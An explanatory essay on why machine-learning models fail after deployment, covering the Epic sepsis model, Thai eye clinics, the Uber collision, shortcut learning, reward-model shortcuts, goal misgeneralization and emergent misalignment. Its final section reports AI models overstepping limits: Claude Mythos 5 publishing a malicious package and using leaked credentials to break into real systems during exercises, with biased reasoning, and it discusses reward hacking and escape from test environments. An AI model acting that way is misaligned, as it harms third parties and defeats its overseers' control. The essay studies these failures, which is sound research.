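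An Epic spokesperson disputed the practical conclusion, telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The model could benefit patients even with a low AUC if its alerts prompted staff to act faster on suspicions they already had.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The old version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90. The improvement can't be credited to the repair of the leak alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and each site retrained the model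 on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) still lists medication among the inputs.

Ordinary tests also had modest success in forecasting how the second version would perform. Epic's own AUCs, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86, close to what the outside researchers found. Local retraining probably helped, because it made each hospital's data in-distribution. But AUC is a poor measure of the burden on staff. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. On a scale of 0 to 100, that threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's setting could get very different results.

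### Dim rooms in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease disappointed its users without misreading many photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. To protect the system's accuracy, its designers had made it reject photographs below a certain quality. Nurses often took the pictures in poor light and under time pressure, and MIT Technology Review's account of the study reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of them. Staff told patients whose pictures were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delay, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

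An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), could not have revealed this because its 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme were all gradable, and the later trouble came from ungradable photographs. The classifier itself seems to have worked well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study that began in late 2018, included 7,651 Thai patients and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease.

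None of the five views addresses this failure, because they are about wrong answers and here the system gave no answer. The shift was a change in the inputs. It would have been easy to forecast with a few hundred ordinary, unlabeled photographs from each clinic, since the rejection rate doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

### A pedestrian away from the crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had computed. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

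| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
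| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its classification changed, so a person walking steadily across the road could look like a series of new, stationary objects. The software also assumed typical goals for road users, which did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

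Engineers wrote the rules about goals and tracking, so those rules were not a learned shortcut that used crosswalks as a proxy for pedestrians. The NTSB's account also gives no evidence that a spurious correlation in training data caused the unstable classifications. A pedestrian with a bicycle may simply have been hard to classify.

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross illegally. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operator training covered such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. An engineer who knew the tracking rules could have predicted that the system would misjudge the path of anyone whose classification kept changing. Uber relied on the operator to handle such cases. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision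 of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the flaw could be fixed, but the new version also differed in other ways, and the company ran the simulation knowing what had gone wrong.

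### Who could have forecast what

| Case | Evidence available beforehand | View that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma rule | A readable rule, and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma | Structural mismatch |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Share of pneumonia cases at each hospital | Shortcut learning or structural mismatch |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Separate sources for positive and negative images | Shortcut learning or structural mismatch |
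| Sepsis model, first version | Inputs that record doctors' suspicions | Structural mismatch |
| Thai eye clinics | Unlabelled photographs from the clinics | None |
| Uber collision | Tracking rules, and known illegal crossings | None |

In the first four cases, the useful evidence was about where the data came from, and finding it did not require looking inside a neural network. The shortcut view also predicts that a network will use such a cue when it is easy to detect, as hospital marks evidently are. Underspecification is harder to credit in any of the six cases. Comparing copies of a network trained from different random seeds would reveal little about a cue that every copy uses, and the COVID-19 networks failed in similar ways despite quite different designs.

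Ordinary test accuracy predicted performance after deployment least well when the test data had the same flaw as the training data. This is consistent with the chest X-ray results, where models that scored better overall did worse on some subsets. These four cases can't show how often this happens, because people wrote about them because of the flaw.

### Failures that reach print

Case reports can show how often failures had a visible warning, but an engineer deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how often models with such a warning fail. Suppose engineers deploy 1,000 models, 50 fail, and 40 of those 50 had a suspicious correlation in their training data that someone could have spotted. The warning was present in 80% of the failures, but the failure rate among models with the warning also depends on how many of the other 950 had it.

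| | Few suspicious correlations among successes | Many suspicious correlations among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a warning | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Successes with a warning | 40 of 950 | 760 of 950 |
| Chance that a model with a warning fails | 40/80 = 50% | 40/800 = 5% |

The published failures would be the same in both columns. In the first, the warning is a strong reason to delay deployment. In the second, 5% of the models with a warning fail, the same rate as among all the models, so the warning doesn't help the engineer predict failure.

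Some evidence suggests that false alarms are common. A shortcut does no harm at a new site if it still holds there, and networks can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray at outside hospitals as well as at their own. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in performance in two of their five comparisons between hospitals. Their pooled network used the clearest shortcut of any case discussed here, but it still performed best of the three networks at Indiana.

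The record is also incomplete in the other direction, because a deployment with no reported failures may never have been examined. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. The first Epic model had been available for about three years before the 2021 validation, and it could have missed most sepsis cases at a hospital without anyone there knowing its error rate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published AUCs for that version range from 0.47 to 0.83, so one validation is a poor guide to the results of others.

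There appears to be no published count of AI incidents that investigators have traced to shortcuts. Published sources make broader attributions. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), for example, names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19. Even a careful count of incidents would supply only the first row of the table above. It would also depend heavily on who classified the incidents, since the Uber collision could be entered under shortcuts, software design or human inattention.

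Filling in the second row would require choosing deployments without regard to how they turned out, recording a forecast for each, and then measuring the results. This looks feasible for sepsis models. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the first. Researchers could draw hospitals at random from both lists, forecast the model's accuracy at each from the hospital's treatment habits and patient mix, and publish the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

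## Whether the explanations hold for language models and agents

A sepsis model has a fixed training set, a label for every patient and a held-out test that matches the training data, but large language models lack such a clear setup. Developers train a language model to predict text from much of the internet, then adjust it with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks, and release it for tasks that nobody listed in advance. When the model is used as an agent, acting through software over many steps, each action changes the inputs it receives next.

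The terms of shortcut learning and underspecification fit language model training loosely. A test is hard to call out-of-distribution when the training data may already include something like it. Pretraining has no task label for features to correlate with, although features can still correlate with concepts, as umbrellas do with rain. In the reward stage, the reward replaces the label, and a model can receive it for an unintended reason. Underspecification applies more directly, because a training pipeline still produces one of many possible models, and speech and language models trained with different random seeds can differ widely on unfamiliar data.

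### Sentence patterns and surnames

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models rely partly on a question's grammatical pattern to answer it. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts using the pattern of a different kind of fact.

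| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The largest model lost as much accuracy as the smallest when the pattern changed, and reversing the meaning of the key words hardly affected any of the models. But the pattern alone was not enough, since accuracy was between 13% and 24% when the researchers filled it with random words. The training set also tied each kind of fact to a single pattern, unlike ordinary text.

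Shaib and colleagues' evidence from existing training data is weaker. They used synonyms to reword questions about the sentiment of short messages. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on questions whose patterns they classed as familiar and 48% on the others. However, they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered the original wording correctly. A model that answers a question correctly will probably also answer a close rewording correctly, whatever the reason for its success, so the method creates part of the gap. They found a similar drop for GPT-4o but call that result speculative because they could not confirm that its training included the same data. They tested no reasoning models.

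Confident false answers may have a similar origin. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often, and the usual methods for detecting false answers, such as looking for low confidence, worked much less well. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

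A confident guess is reasonable in this artificial world. If new people follow the same rule and ρ is 0.9, the surname gives the right city at least 90% of the time. The guess is a fault because the designers wanted the model to answer that the city is unknown. The fault is worse if surnames stop predicting cities, because the answers would then be wrong but still confident, and a forecast based on confidence would miss the errors.

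Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other models on factual questions. Since nobody can measure ρ for real training data, they instead measured how often the things named in the question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models' confidence rose with this overlap, even for wrong answers. Where the overlap was highest, most detection methods were barely better than guessing for the two smaller open models. But things that share many articles are often truly related, so a high overlap does not establish that a spurious correlation caused a particular error.

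### Images and the effect of scale

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images, starting from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that a misleading feature could explain, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. The researchers then generated images with and without each feature, and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

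The researchers tested 15 models, the newest from the first half of 2025. On the original images, all scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, while on ordinary questions they scored between 64% and 85%. These scores do not describe current models. They also can't show how often such errors occur, because the researchers chose images that had misled a model. A more lasting result came from fine-tuning one model on generated images for some of the correlations, which raised its accuracy on others from 35% to 78%. However, the test covered only about 25 correlations, and the model's overall performance fell by about 14%.

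That result encourages people who expect broad data to shrink the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), the largest test of this idea, compared 194 public models that match images to text and separated model size from training-set size. The table gives rank correlations across the models. The CelebA dataset has one spurious feature, the person's gender. UrbanCars has two, the background and a nearby object, which both suggest the type of car.

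| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were no better at avoiding two shortcuts at once. In comparisons where only model size increased, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell by an average of 4.2 points, though it rose nearly as often as it fell. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy either. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

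Data helped more consistently. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Differences in architecture could explain part of that gap, but larger and better-filtered datasets also tended to give better results when the architecture stayed the same. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), by contrast, reports that some newer image-and-text models are more prone to spurious correlations than older ones, and attributes this to larger training sets. This is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, because successive generations of models differ in many ways. Both findings would fit the theory of Marty and colleagues if the larger training sets differed in how many exceptions to the shortcuts they contained.

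### Rewards in place of labels

Other researchers expect the problem to shift to the rewards used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The report calls this kind of fault goal misspecification, because the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want.

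The reward often comes from a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human rater. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. The loss is the same as for a two-class classifier, and the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Gradient starvation can therefore occur here too, if the wording alone is enough to identify the preferred answer in most pairs.

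Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found such a shortcut in reward models that judge answers about images. They trained a model on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out data from the same dataset and 68.1% on the other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered the held-out accuracy by only 1.2 points, so a model could do almost as well from the text alone. The developers of one dataset had made the rejected answers by inserting errors into good ones, which often added irrelevant description. A model could reject those answers for their style without checking them against the image.

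The researchers then used a text-only model to divide the unfamiliar examples into those it judged correctly and those it did not. The ordinary reward models were 39.5 points less accurate, on average, on the second group, but some of those examples may be hard for any model. Better evidence that the shortcut mattered is that accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5% when the researchers gave more weight in training to examples that the text-only model got wrong.

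A shortcut in a reward model is more dangerous than one in a cow classifier because developers use the reward model's scores to train another model. Suppose that longer answers are usually better in the training pairs, and the reward model relies on length. Training against its scores will produce longer answers whether or not they are better, which eventually breaks the correlation between length and quality that made the reward model accurate, just as using the asthma rule breaks the correlation behind it.

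Long tasks add to the difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a small difference between the learned and intended objectives can affect many of an agent's later actions before anyone detects it. Reward models that check each step can expose errors early, but the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

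### Goals that match only in training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

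Both accounts fit this failure. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so training did not specify which was the goal, and the agent learned the shortcut of heading for the end. Varying the coin's position during training separates the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it wherever it was placed.

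A few exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is at the end of every training level except one in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead of maximising the average score. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score, so the exceptional level counts for its full 10 points. The paper proves that this objective rules out the failure in its formal setting, while approximately maximising the average does not. In small simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted wrong goals better than ordinary training did, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. The approach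 still depends on someone making it possible to train on levels where the two goals require different behaviour.

Researchers can sometimes predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in one or two stages to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects it had not had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and a feature that was the target in both stages made new features harder to learn, much as in gradient starvation.

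Brown and Young used these patterns to build a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training goals. The model also predicted choices for types of training sequence that they had not used to fit it. However, the mazes contained only a few features, and the researchers knew all of them. A language model's training involves far more features, and nobody has a list of them.

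### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change much more than the behaviour it targets. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Turner and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

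This is a new form of underspecification. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and a held-out set of medical questions can't distinguish the two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one, as judged by efficiency and stability. This tendency resembles simplicity bias.

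Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by trying different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice. No run produced clearly better behavior on other topics while fitting the training data equally well. As with the copies of ResNet-50 that failed together, a better solution might still exist, but rerunning the training seems a poor way to find it.

The breadth of the effect may be partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged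 prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest. The form of the data also mattered, as rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, reduced the misbehaviour by about half.

They argue against explaining the effect as a switch to an evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation with an intervention. The study identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Suppressing these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model produced misbehaviour up to 45.4% of the time. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation with distance. The two findings may be compatible, because distance could determine which prompts activate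 an existing structure.

Some of the evidence may itself depend on a shortcut. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could reverse the misbehaviour almost at once, then traced most of this apparent recovery to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misbehaviour and recovery.

### Prompts that leave the task open

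An underspecified prompt differs from an underspecified pipeline in that the user's request permits several answers from one finished model. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a program that returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

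Many methods for detecting vague requests assume that a model will answer a vague request differently when asked several times. Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using simple programming tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They asked for ten programs per task and ran them to compare their behaviour. All ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. On 23% to 55% of tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly 10% for the original descriptions.

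"Wrong" here means different from the benchmark's intended behavior, which no reader could reliably guess from a vague request. The practical problem is that the model's output gave no sign of uncertainty. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, a system asked clarifying questions whenever the programs disagreed. This raised the success rate on the ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question.

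Ten identical programs are also weak evidence that a model has only one reading of a task. If it chose another reading 26% of the time, ten samples would still all agree about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out a reading that appears 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis found that drawing more samples revealed some of the alternative readings, but the computation required grew in proportion to the number of samples.

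### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

The behavior of deployed agents is harder to explain than the results of these experiments. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but an outside partner's set-up error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

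In its first account, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in its September assessment, after further tests. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw single outputs from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic now names two faults: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

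Those names describe the conduct. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it offers several hypotheses. Many training tasks are simulations, so the models may lean towards concluding that they are in one when they are uncertain. Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, is the main reason some of its models try to escape test environments more often than others. It thinks Mythos 5's unusually bad conduct probably stems in part from the omission of certain training tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

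However, milder biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. The set-up error also can't explain a separate incident, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

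The tests before release did not reveal conduct this severe. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with the extra tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that can't be solved within its rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't know how often comparable conditions arise in ordinary use, so these rates support predictions only about what the models would do if such conditions arose.
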